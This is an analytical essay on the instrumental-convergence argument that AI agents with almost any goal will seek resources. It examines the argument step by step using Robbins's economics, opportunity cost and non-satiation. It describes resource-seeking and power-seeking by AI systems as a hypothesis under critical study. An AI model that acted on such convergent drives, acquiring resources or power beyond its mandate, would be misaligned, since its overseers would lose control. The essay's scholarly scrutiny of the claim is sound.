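# Scarcity, competing ends and the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek resources

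## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same things, because those things help with almost any goal. The standard example is resources, such as money, energy, matter and computing power. Writers on artificial intelligence use the idea to argue that a capable enough machine will try to acquire resources whatever its makers built it to do. Much of this reasoning appeared earlier in economics. Economists had long described choice as the use of limited means for competing ends. They usually assumed that people would rather have more than less, and they treated money as a means to almost anything.

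The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the case with a chess-playing robot. The conference paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) opens by warning that such a robot will be dangerous unless its designers take great care. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains why it would seek resources. The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players, which doesn't itself involve money or hardware. But more computing power would help it run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire chess tutors. Omohundro therefore concludes that it will try to get money and computing power. A strong chess program might not learn much from a tutor, but the claim about computing power seems plausible.

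Saying that the robot "wants" computing power is shorthand. Its program scores possible futures by the number of games won and picks the action with the highest expected score. If that action is buying a faster processor, the robot buys one.

That description already excludes ordinary chess software. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, objects that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the space of moves its programmers defined. Such a program has no option to buy a processor, however much computing power it gets. But Omohundro has in mind a system that acts in the wider world and can work out how its actions affect its chess.

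### The six steps

Without the chess, the reasoning runs as follows. The first five steps are premises and the sixth is the conclusion.

1. An agent's ends, the things it is trying to bring about, may be anything at all. The economist Lionel Robbins took the same starting point: for Robbins (1932), in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, economics is "entirely neutral between ends".
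2. The means to those ends are scarce and have alternative uses. This comes from Robbins's definition of economics, which Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, describes as still the most widely used.
3. With more means, an agent can get better results. The economic counterpart is non-satiation, the usual textbook assumption that some further change in what an agent has would always leave it better off.
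4. Some means serve nearly every end. In economics money plays this part, since it buys whatever is for sale.
5. Acquiring more of these means is worth what it costs. Economists make the comparison at the margin: an agent does well to go on acquiring for as long as one more unit brings it more than it gives up to get that unit.
6. So agents with almost any end will seek to acquire them. The step from "worth it" to "will" relies on the rational agent of economic theory, who takes whichever available action best serves its ends.

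The argument is interesting because it would let us predict part of what an agent will do without knowing its goal. Under step 1, a machine may want anything, which seems to make its behaviour unpredictable, but under step 4, very different goals require some of the same resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines one agent that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi for ever. Their goals have nothing in common, but both projects need energy and computing power, so an observer who doesn't know which agent he is facing can still guess at part of what it will do.

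Omohundro's 2013 text skips step 5, going directly from the remark that more resources usually permit better outcomes to the subgoal of getting them. Bostrom considers what an agent must give up to get more resources. He expects this to become very little for an agent with advanced technology, but grants that an agent without it may often do better to leave its holdings as they are.

The wording of step 6 also varies. Omohundro said "almost all goals" in a 2008 lecture, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), and wrote "most goals" five years after the lecture. Bostrom's phrase, "a wide range of final goals", is weaker than either, because a wide range can still be a small fraction of all the goals an agent could have.

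### Ends, means and what a choice costs

An end is whatever an agent is trying to bring about. The term does not imply approval, so revenge can be an end just as a good supper can. Means are whatever the agent uses to achieve an end, such as time, goods or other people's services. A resource is a means that an agent can acquire, hold and use, such as a bank balance or a tank of fuel.

Economists call a means scarce when there is too little of it to satisfy every end it could serve, whether or not it is rare. Robbins's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Economics*, gives air as an example of something that is not scarce, because there is so much of it that people can breathe it without giving up anything else. Half a tin of paint is plenty for someone with one door to paint but scarce for someone with a whole house. Since scarcity depends on the ends as well as the amount available, step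 2 does not simply follow from step 1. Robbins thought it conceivable that creatures might exist with ends so limited that nothing was scarce for them, but he thought humans were in a different position because they have many wants and only twenty-four hours in the day.

Where a means is scarce, each use of it has an opportunity cost, which is the best alternative that the agent gives up. Robbins's example is a person who would like to be both a philosopher and a mathematician but learns too slowly to become both completely in one lifetime, so time spent on one subject limits how much he can master of the other. Similarly, the opportunity cost of an evening at the theatre is the best other use of the same hours and ticket money.

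A final goal is something that an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Money is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone, because people seek it, as Robbins puts it, for the things on which they may spend it. His exception is the miser, who wants the money itself. Omohundro calls the instrumental goals that many different agents share "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He remarks that nobody would normally speak of a drive to fill out a tax return. Yet filing taxes is an instrumental goal for people with all sorts of final goals, since failing to file causes trouble that would interfere with most of them.

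A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A commuter's utility function might give 10 to arriving early, 8 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving late. The numbers represent which outcomes he would choose over others and, when outcomes are uncertain, which risks he would take. They need not measure pleasure or anything else in his head.

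Chance enters through expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*),

where p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, and u(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. Say a taxi is certain to get the commuter there on time, for an expected utility of 8. The bus has a 70% chance of arriving early and a 30% chance of arriving late, which makes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. He takes the taxi. If the chance of an early bus rose to 90%, the bus would score 9 and he would take that.

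Most versions of the argument are about expected-utility maximisers, which are agents that always choose the action with the highest expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls expected-utility maximisation "undeniably a substantive assumption". He adds that the assumption concerns how an agent pursues its goals and leaves open what the goals are, because any ranking of outcomes is compatible with maximising. Steps 1 and 6 are therefore consistent, since agents can have different goals and still pursue them in the same way.

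### Useful, worth acquiring, acquired

People who say that agents will "want" resources may be making any of three claims. The first is that more resources would be useful to the agent. The second is that the agent has reason to acquire them, given what acquiring them would take. The third is that the agent will in fact acquire them.

The chess robot shows that a resource can be useful without being worth acquiring. Suppose the robot has ten days in which to win games, plays ten games a day, and wins 60% of them. It can expect 60 wins. If it instead spends the first two days earning money for a faster processor, it has 80 games left to play. The opportunity cost of the processor is the 20 games not played, or 12 expected wins. If the processor raises the robot's winning rate to 80%, the robot can expect 64 wins, so the processor is worth buying. If the rate rises only to 70%, the robot can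 expect 56 wins. The processor would still be useful, since the robot would be more likely to win any game it played, but it would not be worth two days of lost play. The winning rate would have to rise above 75% for the robot to gain from buying it.

The robot may not make a purchase even when it would be worthwhile. It may never consider the purchase, or it may miscalculate whether it is worthwhile. It may also be a system whose behaviour no utility function describes very well.

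Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains two claims. The first is that certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and the second, which he says the first implies, is that those things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and he points out that several later writers, including Leonard Dung, define instrumental convergence as the first claim alone. In Tarsney's informal version, which falls between the two, something is a convergent instrumental goal if most final goals make it instrumentally rational to pursue it. Readers who move between these authors can easily take support for one claim as support for another.

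Thorstad separates the two halves because the first is about goals and the second is about agents, who usually have several goals. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

Which of the three claims hold for the bank robbery depends on which of Thorstad's goals count. He has a reason to rob the bank if only the goals that money serves count, but not if everything he cares about does. On the fuller count, the loot is useful to him but not worth acquiring by robbery. It is better to count everything, because a utility function, as economists understand it, already covers everything that matters to the agent. "Worth acquiring" then means worth acquiring all things considered. An agent that maximises expected utility without error acquires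 whatever is worth acquiring in this sense, so for that agent the second and third claims are either both true or both false. For any other agent, the second can be true and the third false. Intelligence may make this less likely, since Bostrom holds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has.

The claims also need different kinds of evidence. An argument about what resources can do may show that they are useful. Showing that they are worth acquiring also requires knowing what the agent must give up to get them and what other ends it has. Claims about what existing systems will do can be tested by observation, as *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tries to do. It treats instrumental convergence as the conditional thesis that certain behaviour is useful under some conditions, and then examines what language models produce on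 six kinds of task. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1 for signs of convergent reasoning, with a cut-off of 0.5.

An agent that acquires resources may acquire few or many. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, and most people pursue money about that much. Far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Writers who worry about machines have that last extreme in mind, but step 6 does not specify an amount.

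## Robbins's definition: competing ends and scarce means

The first two steps of the argument are that an agent's ends may be anything at all and that its means are scarce. Both go back to Robbins, who wrote in 1932 that economics studies human behaviour "as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". This definition does not refer to money, markets or wanting more than one already has.

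### Opera dancers, war and a parrot

Most English-speaking economists of the time defined their subject as the study of the causes of material welfare. Robbins had learned this definition as a student at the London School of Economics (LSE), where the main textbook was *Wealth*, by his teacher Edwin Cannan. He called it the "materialist" definition and admitted that it sounds right, since people often use "economic" to mean something like "material", but he objected that it does not fit what economists actually do.

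Robbins began with wages. Economists use one theory to explain the wages of a sewage collector and those of an orchestra's members, although only the sewage collector does much for anyone's material welfare. What wages buy isn't always material either. A worker may spend them on bread or on a seat at the theatre, and a theory of wages that covered only the money spent on bread would be useless.

Robbins took the example of opera dancers from Adam Smith, who listed them among unproductive workers, along with churchmen, lawyers and buffoons, because their labour leaves no lasting object behind. By the 1930s economists, including Cannan, had dropped this view and counted any work as productive if there was a demand for it. Robbins thought that they should have dropped the materialist definition of economics at the same time. Economists explain a dancer's fee in the same way as a cook's, so their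 explanations can't be about material welfare. Robbins considered it playing with words to say that opera contributes to material welfare by sending the businessman back to his factory refreshed.

Cannan had also called the political economy of war "a contradiction in terms", apparently because war does not cause material welfare. Robbins replied that people organising a war could hardly manage without economics, since they have to withdraw goods and services from other uses. He noted that Cannan had made the remark in a book full of economic analysis of wartime problems. Howson found in Robbins's lecture notes that the example came from his own teaching. In 1926–27 he gave a course on the economic problems of war, and later realised he had talked for some fifteen hours about a topic that lay outside economics by the definition he was teaching elsewhere.

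The objection that Robbins considered crushing is about leisure. On Cannan's definition, Robinson Crusoe's activity is economic when he digs potatoes and non-economic when he talks to his parrot. But Crusoe has limited hours and must divide them between the potatoes and the parrot. That looks like an economic decision, yet half of it falls outside the definition. And if Crusoe went home and talked to the parrot on stage, the same conversations would earn him money.

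Robbins concluded that economists should define their subject as an aspect of activity, rather than as a kind of activity, as they had been trying to do. Growing potatoes and writing philosophy both have an economic aspect to the extent that people give up other things they want in order to do them.

### What makes a problem economic

To identify this aspect, Robbins considered a man living alone who divides his time between work and leisure. The man wants more income and more leisure than he has, and he can use any given hour for either, so he has to choose. Robbins thought the man's behaviour has the form of choice even if he never deliberates. More generally, people have various ends and limited time and means for achieving them, and they can put the same time and means to more than one use.

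Having several ends does not create an economic problem if the means are ample. Someone who wants to do two things and has plenty of time and materials for both can do both, so they have nothing to economise.

Limited means are not enough either. Robbins's example is manna, the food that fell from heaven in the Bible. It may have been scarce, but if nobody could exchange it or keep it for later, nobody could economise it. (The example works only if the person is eating alone, since a father could have put his portion to another use by giving it to his child.) A concert ticket that the holder can't sell or give away is similar, because he can only use it to attend the concert, even though he could spend the evening on something else.

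Means can be ample because an agent has a great deal or because it wants very little, like the creatures of limited ends that Robbins thought conceivable. He called scarcity an "empirical accident", which people know about from observing the world and their own wants. Scarcity would end if everything people desired were so plentiful that it had no price and replacing it took no effort that could have served another end. Robbins saw no sign of that, and he rejected the view that modern machinery had made the economics of scarcity obsolete. Machines had reduced the share of human effort that went into basic necessities, but goods still had prices and costs.

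Those undemanding creatures matter more for the argument about resources than they did for economics. Robbins was writing about people, whose wants he could observe, but step 1 also allows agents with very modest ends. A creature that wanted only to lie in the sun, and lived on an empty beach where the sun always shone, would have no use for a second beach, so step 2 is false of it. Anyone who applies step 2 to agents in general therefore needs either evidence about their ends, like the evidence Robbins had for people, or a reason to think that such modest ends are rare.

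Robbins's conditions do not imply that people with scarce means will acquire more of them. He described economics as the study of how people dispose of scarce means, that is, how they divide what they have among its possible uses. In his example, the man living alone can use his time to increase his income, but he also wants leisure. If he values leisure highly enough, he will stop working even though he could still use more income.

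The conditions do not require other people, either. Robbins objected to restricting economics to buying and selling, as some economists wanted, because Crusoe and the planners of a communist state also have limited means and many possible uses for them. He thought Crusoe would learn little from an economist, because Crusoe can see his whole problem himself. Robbins expected economic analysis to be most useful in a market, where it is much harder to trace how one person's spending affects everyone else's wages and prices.

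### Sybarites and ascetics

Robbins's neutrality between ends follows from this definition. If a problem is economic because means are scarce, then any end that requires scarce means can create an economic problem, whether the end is noble or base. He illustrated this with a community of sybarites, people who live for gross and sensual pleasures. An economist can describe how they allocate their means among these pleasures. Then a preacher like Savonarola, the friar who denounced luxury in Renaissance Florence, converts them, and they become ascetics who are disgusted by their old pleasures.

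The economist needs no new theory to describe what happens next. Demand has changed, so the rent of vineyards falls and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. People who used to divide their time between orgies and sleep now divide it between prayer and good works. Robbins aimed the story at critics such as Thomas Carlyle, who had called economics a "pig-philosophy". He also objected to economists who excluded disreputable trades from the subject. Cannan had written that nobody regarded church indulgences as economic goods, and Robbins asked whether their sale had not affected people's incomes and their spending on other things.

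Robbins also did not assume that people are selfish. He wrote that the people in an economic theory may be pure egoists, pure altruists or, more probably, a mixture. A man may buy his bread from a baker he likes even though another baker sells it a little cheaper. When economists assume that a buyer always goes to the cheapest seller, they assume only that the buyer does not count the seller's happiness among his ends in that transaction. Robbins thought this assumption best described trustees, who have to get good terms for somebody else's estate.

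Robbins also held that good ends sometimes conflict. Sir Josiah Stamp, whose railway company had decided to spare a sixteenth-century house in Birmingham, had argued that attention to beauty would increase material welfare in the long run. Robbins sympathised, but he thought that the choice is sometimes "either bread or a lily", and that people who then choose beauty should not expect it to increase their material welfare as well.

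The same economic theory describes the sybarites' economy before and after their conversion, though almost everything else about that economy changes. But the economist had to know what the people now wanted before predicting that the rent of vineyards would fall. Robbins wrote that economic theory alone gives nobody grounds for saying that caviar is a good and carrion a nuisance. He thought that even the demand for herrings might change if the buyers' theological views changed. His claim that one theory applies whatever people want is therefore different from Omohundro and Bostrom's. They predict some of the things that agents will pursue whatever they want, and that prediction makes instrumental convergence interesting.

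The amount of wealth also depends on people's ends. Robbins observed that ascetics may have more of certain goods than they have any use for, while sybarites with the same goods would be poor. He gave the armistice of 11 November 1918 as a real example. At five minutes to eleven that morning, Britain's guns, explosives and lathes were wealth. Ten minutes later they were no longer wealth but an embarrassment, although they had not changed physically. The Ministry of Munitions ordered its factories to finish any material more than 60 per cent complete, and the factories kept producing unwanted artillery for weeks.

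Step 4, the claim that some means serve nearly every end, has to hold under changes like these. Vineyards and artillery do not fit it. Time is a better candidate, since the sybarites and the ascetics both have to divide up their day. Robbins thought that the various kinds of natural resources and labour could serve an almost infinite variety of purposes, which comes close to step 4. But he was describing how many uses these things have in a human economy, and a particular agent might still have no use for them.

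### Crusoe's wood

Robbins's definition allows any kind of end, but he did not think every problem of achieving an end was economic. He used another Crusoe example to explain why. Crusoe has a limited stock of wood that he can't replace for the time being. If he wants it only to make a fire of a given size, how he uses it depends entirely on what he knows about making fires. Robbins called this a technical problem. If Crusoe also needs wood to fence the ground around his cabin, he must decide how much to burn and how much to build with. His problem is now economic, and he can't solve it with knowledge of fires and fences alone, however much he has. Following the economist Hans Mayer, Robbins said that a technical problem has one end and many means, while an economic problem has many ends and many means.

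Suppose Crusoe has 100 logs, each log burns for an hour, and a metre of fence takes five logs. He can have 100 hours of fire and no fence, 20 metres of fence and no fire, or something in between, such as 50 hours and 10 metres. Each metre of fence means five fewer hours of fire, or ten fewer if he builds a stove in which a log burns for two hours. Technical knowledge is enough to work out what is possible and what he gives up with each choice, but to choose he must also know how much he minds the cold and how much he minds goats getting into his vegetables.

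Robbins used the distinction to criticise the enthusiasm of his time for mass production. A blacksmith in a small, isolated village would become more technically efficient by specialising in one type of horseshoe, but he would be foolish to do so, because after he had made a certain number in one size, his neighbours would need other sizes more.

The line between technical and economic problems is less sharp than the Crusoe example implies. Robbins had to stipulate that Crusoe wants the wood for one purpose and at one time. If Crusoe wants a fire every night through the winter, he can't burn the same wood tonight and next week, so it has alternative uses even though he wants it only for fires. An agent with a single goal, such as Omohundro's chess robot, can face opportunity costs in the same way. We could keep Mayer's formula by counting tonight's fire and next week's fire as different ends,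 but then almost every agent would have more than one end.

A utility function can make several competing ends look like one. Suppose that Crusoe ranks his options by multiplying the hours of fire by the metres of fence. Then 60 hours and 8 metres score 480, and so do 40 hours and 12 metres. The best he can do is 50 hours and 10 metres, which score 500. In what economists call constrained maximisation, an agent picks the option with the highest utility among those its means allow. Crusoe could now describe himself as having one end, a high score. He still trades fire against fence, but his scoring rule now determines how much of one he will give up for the other.

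Robbins did not object to this in principle. In a footnote, he left open whether all human conduct serves one ultimate end, since economists need only the particular objectives that people act on. He would have accepted a ranking instead of a score, though, because he held that people's valuations put things in order but do not measure a quantity.

### Where the definition came from

Robbins claimed no originality. In his preface he acknowledged a special debt to the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises and to the English economist Philip Wicksteed's *The Common Sense of Political Economy*. His footnote to the definition cites Mises, Carl Menger, whose work the later Austrian economists built on, and several others, but not Wicksteed, so a reader could easily conclude that the definition came from the Austrian economists.

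Howson disagrees, and concludes from Robbins's notebooks from the 1920s that the definition owed most to Wicksteed. In the autumn of 1926 Robbins was still teaching his students that economics is about material wellbeing, though he later wrote "No No" in the margin. He was still using Cannan's definition a year later, at Oxford. By the end of 1928 he had his own definition, in lecture notes where he refers to Wicksteed more than once. In the part that defends the new definition, the only other economist he mentions with approval is Joseph Schumpeter. Almost none of the references to Austrian economists in the published book appear in the lecture notes from which he wrote it. He added them later, partly under the influence of Friedrich Hayek, who had joined him at LSE. Hugh Dalton, a former colleague who read the manuscript, commented on "the usual superlative bouquets to Mises".

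This is better evidence about the footnotes than about where Robbins got his ideas. By 1925 he had read Mises's book on socialism and made a note of what Mises meant by "economic". He recalled in his autobiography that he had been immersed in the work of the Austrians as well as Wicksteed when the definition came to him, and that it followed naturally from their work. Denis O'Brien, who wrote an intellectual biography of Robbins, doubts that anyone can fully separate the two influences, because Robbins took from the Austrians mainly what agreed with Wicksteed.

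Menger's influence is the hardest to assess. Robbins cited some twenty pages of his *Principles* in support of the definition, and elsewhere praised him for a theory of value that did not depend on any theory of pleasure. Mises's influence on particular passages is easier to see, because Robbins cited him on the limits of human time, the difficulties of planning without prices, and whether a war can be uneconomical. Robbins clearly admired Wicksteed. In 1927 he wrote to tell Wicksteed how much the *Common Sense* had meant to him, but the letter arrived on the day Wicksteed died, and he never read it.

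### How economists received it

Economists were slow to accept the definition, though it now looks natural. Howson mentions that many of the first reviews were very critical. Backhouse and Medema (2009), in *Defining economics*, trace the dispute that followed and find that acceptance took about three decades, until the early 1960s. The definition came to dominate the professional literature, but a significant number of economists still dissented.

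Backhouse and Medema also argue that the definition could seem to justify both the later narrowing of economic theory to constrained maximisation, or rational choice, and economists' moves into other social sciences. If every use of scarce means has an economic aspect, an economist may feel entitled to study voting or family life as well as prices. Economists contested both developments, as they had contested the definition.

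Robbins's views on method suited a more formal kind of economics. Howson reports that Robbins, in the lectures behind the book, described pure economic analysis as "exercises in logic", in which the economist draws out everything that his assumptions imply. Axiomatic theories work in much the same way, except that the theorist states the assumptions formally at the start. But Robbins took scarcity from observation, and he did not define economic behaviour as maximising anything. His man living alone faces an economic problem even if he solves it badly, so the rational agent of step 6 is a further assumption.

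### Witztum's objection

The economist Amos Witztum objects to this neutrality about ends. He argues that by ignoring ends, economists who follow Robbins implicitly put wealth, or means in general, in their place. An economist who declines to discuss what people should want could, for example, still tell them that greater means would help them get it. He may then start to judge policies by whether they leave people with more, and end up treating wealth as the goal even though nobody chose it.

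Much of what Robbins wrote contradicts this, starting with his view that money is only a means. He quoted David Ricardo's remark that a political economist may tell you how to become rich but should not advise you to prefer riches to indolence. If a country puts a tariff on wheat to protect its food supply in wartime, he wrote, we can't call the tariff uneconomical merely because it makes consumers poorer. We would have to show that the country could have secured its food at a smaller sacrifice.

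Robbins also did not ignore ends in the sense the charge requires. He refused to judge them, but he needed to know what they were to say anything about vineyards or artillery. The same goods may be wealth to lovers of luxury and worthless to ascetics, so an economist who disregarded ends could not say whether a community had become richer. Robbins even thought that strict economic writing should avoid the word "wealth". On his usage, a scarce good that became plentiful enough to be free would no longer count as wealth, so people would seem to have grown poorer because they had more of it.

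The charge is stronger against Robbins's treatment of policy. On his view, an economist may fault a policy only for using more scarce means than its end requires. An adviser who can object only to waste will naturally pay more attention to means than to ends. As an example of a public end, Robbins chose the satisfaction of individual demands "as reflected in the price system". People can express an end in prices only if they have something to spend, so someone with twice the money has more influence on what the economy produces, even if his wants are no more urgent. Robbins said that he was assuming this end, and he acknowledged that prices depend on the initial distribution of property. He also named ends that people can't fully secure by buying things for themselves, such as freedom from infectious disease. But a less careful economist could easily adopt the assumption and forget these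 qualifications.

In another footnote, Robbins accepted that people may come to want purchasing power for its own sake, and that the economy will change if they do. But he treated this desire as one possible end among many, which economists would have to discover by observation, as they would a taste for wine. So Witztum describes a mistake that Robbins's readers could make more than one that Robbins made himself. An economist needs a separate assumption about preferences to get from "we do not judge what people want" to "people want more".

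## Non-satiation: the assumption that more is better

Robbins defined economics without assuming that people want more, but economists who build theories of what people buy nearly always make this assumption, which they call non-satiation. It supports step 3 of the argument, the claim that an agent with more means can get better results. Part of that claim is true of any agent, whatever its ends, but the rest is true only of agents with ends of a certain kind. Since step 1 allows any ends at all, the second part needs a separate assumption.

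### Three versions of the assumption

Economists state the assumption in terms of bundles. A bundle is a list of amounts of goods, so (6, 3) might be six loaves and three bottles of wine. The notation *x* ≻ *y* means that the agent prefers bundle *x* to bundle *y*. The University of Wisconsin's *Lecture 8*, a set of notes for economics students, defines three versions. From strongest to weakest, they are:

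- **Strong monotonicity.** If *x* has at least as much of every good as *y*, and more of at least one, then *x* ≻ *y*. In symbols, *x* ≥ *y* and *x* ≠ *y* imply *x* ≻ *y*.
- **Monotonicity.** If *x* has more of every good than *y*, then *x* ≻ *y*. In symbols, *x* ≫ *y* implies *x* ≻ *y*.
- **Local non-satiation.** Near any bundle there is a better one. In symbols, for every *x* and every ε > 0 there is a bundle *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε and *x*′ ≻ *x*.

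Someone who wants shoes only in pairs has monotone preferences, because more left and more right shoes make more pairs, but not strongly monotone ones, because he gains nothing from an extra left shoe alone.

Under local non-satiation, the better bundle need not contain more of everything. A householder who likes heat and dislikes smoke may be no better off with more of both, so his preferences are not monotone. They are still locally non-satiated, because he would always be better off with slightly more heat and the same smoke. Monotone preferences are always locally non-satiated, since adding a tiny amount of every good gives a better bundle nearby. Local non-satiation does exclude an agent that dislikes every good, because no bundle would be better for that agent than having nothing.

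An agent with a satiation point, an outcome it likes at least as much as every other, is not locally non-satiated. But an agent can also violate local non-satiation without having a satiation point. Suppose a program can use computing power only in whole machines. If it has one machine, a tenth of another doesn't help it, although a second whole machine would. Local non-satiation means that an agent's utility function has no local maximum, no point that is at least as good as every point close to it.

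### What a larger budget guarantees

An agent's budget set contains every bundle of goods it can afford. If prices are *p* and the agent's wealth is *w*, these are the bundles *x* whose total cost *p*·*x* is at most *w*. When wealth rises, the agent can still afford all of these bundles, as well as some new ones, so the best bundle it can afford can't be worse than the old best.

Let *v*(*w*) be the agent's best attainable utility, that is, the utility of the best bundle it can afford with wealth *w* at the given prices. Then

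*w*′ > *w* implies *v*(*w*′) ≥ *v*(*w*).

This result requires no assumption about what the agent likes. A hermit who inherits a fortune can leave it in the bank and live as he did before. But the result does assume that prices, preferences and other people's behaviour stay fixed, and that the agent picks its best option. If the hermit's inheritance attracts burglars, he may well be worse off, because other people's behaviour has changed along with his budget. The result also leaves out what the agent gave up to get the extra wealth.

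We need local non-satiation to prove that more wealth makes the agent strictly better off. We first show that the agent spends all its wealth, *w*. Suppose that *x*\*, the best bundle it can afford, costs less than *w*. Then the agent can also afford every bundle close enough to *x*\*, because a tiny change in quantities makes only a tiny change in cost. By local non-satiation, one of those bundles is better than *x*\*, which contradicts the assumption that *x*\* is the best it can afford. So the best bundle must cost exactly *w*, a result economists call Walras's law.

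Now raise wealth to *w*′. The agent could go on buying *x*\*, but that would leave money unspent, and we have just seen that the best bundle never does. So some bundle that it can now afford is better than *x*\*, and

*w*′ > *w* implies *v*(*w*′) > *v*(*w*).

In *Question about local non satiation*, a reply to a reader, the textbook author Jehle (2002) says the non-satiation axiom serves to put the consumer's choice on the budget line, not inside it. Together with continuity, it does this whenever a best bundle exists. No best bundle exists if a good is free and the consumer always wants more of it. In a proof about whole economies, *Tractable General Equilibrium* (2025) uses the budget constraint alone to show that consumers spend no more than they have, and uses non-satiation only to show that they spend all of it.

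Suppose one good costs 1 and another costs 2, and an agent's utility is the amount of the first times the amount of the second, *xy*. With wealth 12 it can afford (4, 4) or (8, 2), which both give utility 16. Its best choice is to spend half its wealth on each good, which buys (6, 3) and gives utility 18. With wealth 16 it can buy (8, 4), for a utility of 32. In general, the highest utility it can reach with wealth *w* is *v*(*w*) = *w*²/8, which rises with wealth.

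The increase from 18 to 32 means that the agent is better off, but it doesn't measure by how much. If we use the square root of *xy* instead, the agent ranks every bundle as before and makes the same choices, but its score rises from about 4.2 to about 5.7. Only the order of the scores matters, unless we also want to describe choices under risk.

If the agent now has a satiation point at (3, 2), its utility falls as it moves away from that bundle in any direction. One such utility function is −(*x* − 3)² − (*y* − 2)². The bundle costs 3 + 4 = 7. With wealth 4.5, the agent's best choice is (2.5, 1), which gives utility −1.25. With wealth 7, it buys (3, 2), which gives utility 0. With wealth 12, it still buys (3, 2) and has 5 left over, so wealth above 7 doesn't increase its utility.

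More goods would make this agent worse off, since (4, 3) scores −2, but more wealth would not, because the agent can leave it unspent. When its wealth is below 7, extra wealth always helps it, just as it helps the agent with no satiation point. An observer who saw the two agents only below that level would see both spend everything, and could easily conclude that both would always want more.

### Diminishing utility is not satiation

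The tenth loaf of bread in a week is usually worth less to its owner than the first. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and people often confuse it with satiation. If the utility of *x* loaves is √*x*, the first loaf adds 1 and the hundredth adds about 0.05. Each additional loaf adds less but always adds something, so the agent never reaches a satiation point.

An agent's utility can have an upper limit even if the agent is never sated. If utility is *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the number of units it has, ten units give about 0.91 and a hundred give about 0.99. Utility rises with every extra unit but never reaches 1. Such an agent would accept any extra unit that required no effort or sacrifice, though it might not do much to get one.

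An agent can also have enough of one good and not of another. Suppose someone wants three cups of tea a day and no more, but always wants more books. Once he has his tea, he spends any further money on books. His preferences are locally non-satiated because of the books alone, so extra wealth keeps making him better off. If he couldn't buy books, extra wealth would stop making him better off once he could afford three cups a day.

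In some settings a satiation point is unavoidable. If an agent's preferences are continuous, meaning that small enough changes in outcomes never reverse a strict preference, and the set of possible outcomes is closed and bounded, then at least one outcome is as good as or better than all the others. A set is bounded if no quantity in it can grow without limit, and closed if it includes its own edges. For example, the set of lengths under one metre has no longest length because it leaves out one metre itself. Allouch and Le Van (2008), in *Walras and dividends equilibrium with possibly satiated consumers*, point out that a bounded set of choices is unsurprising, since people consume things over a limited time.

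So non-satiation is strictly false of any agent with continuous preferences in a world that is finite in this sense. But such an agent can still take a lot to satisfy. If Omohundro's chess robot has a hundred games to play, its best outcome is to win all hundred, and it may need a great deal of computing power to get close. An agent that wants as much gold as possible reaches its satiation point only when it has all the gold there is. Step 3 depends on whether the agent can reach its satiation point with the resources it already has.

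### Why theorists assume it

Economists adopted non-satiation partly because it makes the theory testable, not because they had found that people are insatiable. The Wisconsin notes point out that without it, we could explain any purchase by saying that the buyer was indifferent between all his options and chose at random. Local non-satiation is enough to rule this out, and it is weak enough that many economists readily accept it.

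Results about whole markets also depend on non-satiation. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys the best bundle he can afford at the going prices, and the total people want to buy equals the total available. By the first welfare theorem, no rearrangement of the goods could then make one person better off without making another worse off. According to *The Effects of Bliss on Welfare Economics*, all neoclassical proofs about welfare assume that people are not sated.

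The proof shows where the assumption comes in. Suppose some rearrangement made Anna better off and left Ben no worse off. Anna's new bundle must cost more than her wealth, or she would have bought it already. Ben's new bundle must cost at least as much as his wealth. If it cost less, then by local non-satiation he could afford a slightly different bundle that he liked better, and he would have bought that instead. Together the new bundles therefore cost more than Anna and Ben's total wealth. But this is impossible, because they contain the same goods as the old bundles at the same prices.

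The first welfare theorem can fail if someone is sated. Suppose Anna and Ben own five apples each. Anna always wants more apples, but Ben has no use for more than three. He doesn't mind having the extra two, so he keeps all five. Each has a bundle they like at least as much as any other they can afford, so this is a competitive equilibrium. Yet giving two of Ben's apples to Anna would make her better off without making him worse off.

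If spare apples are a nuisance to Ben, there is no equilibrium. He buys exactly three, and Anna can afford exactly five at any positive price, because the value of her own apples rises and falls with the price. That leaves two apples without a buyer. If the price falls to zero, Anna wants more apples than exist. Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved in 1954 that a competitive equilibrium exists under certain conditions. Non-satiation is one of them, and Allouch and Le Van describe it as seemingly innocuous and say economists have examined it much less than the others.

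### Economies with satiated people

*Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices* (Aumann and Drèze, 1986) traces the failure of equilibrium in markets like Anna and Ben's to traders who, whatever the prices, can buy all they want and still have money left. Because they don't spend that money, others can't sell enough to pay for the remaining goods. The usual remedy is to give the unspent money to people who want more, as extra income that economists call a dividend. If Anna receives the value of two apples, she can buy seven while Ben buys three, and no apples are left over.

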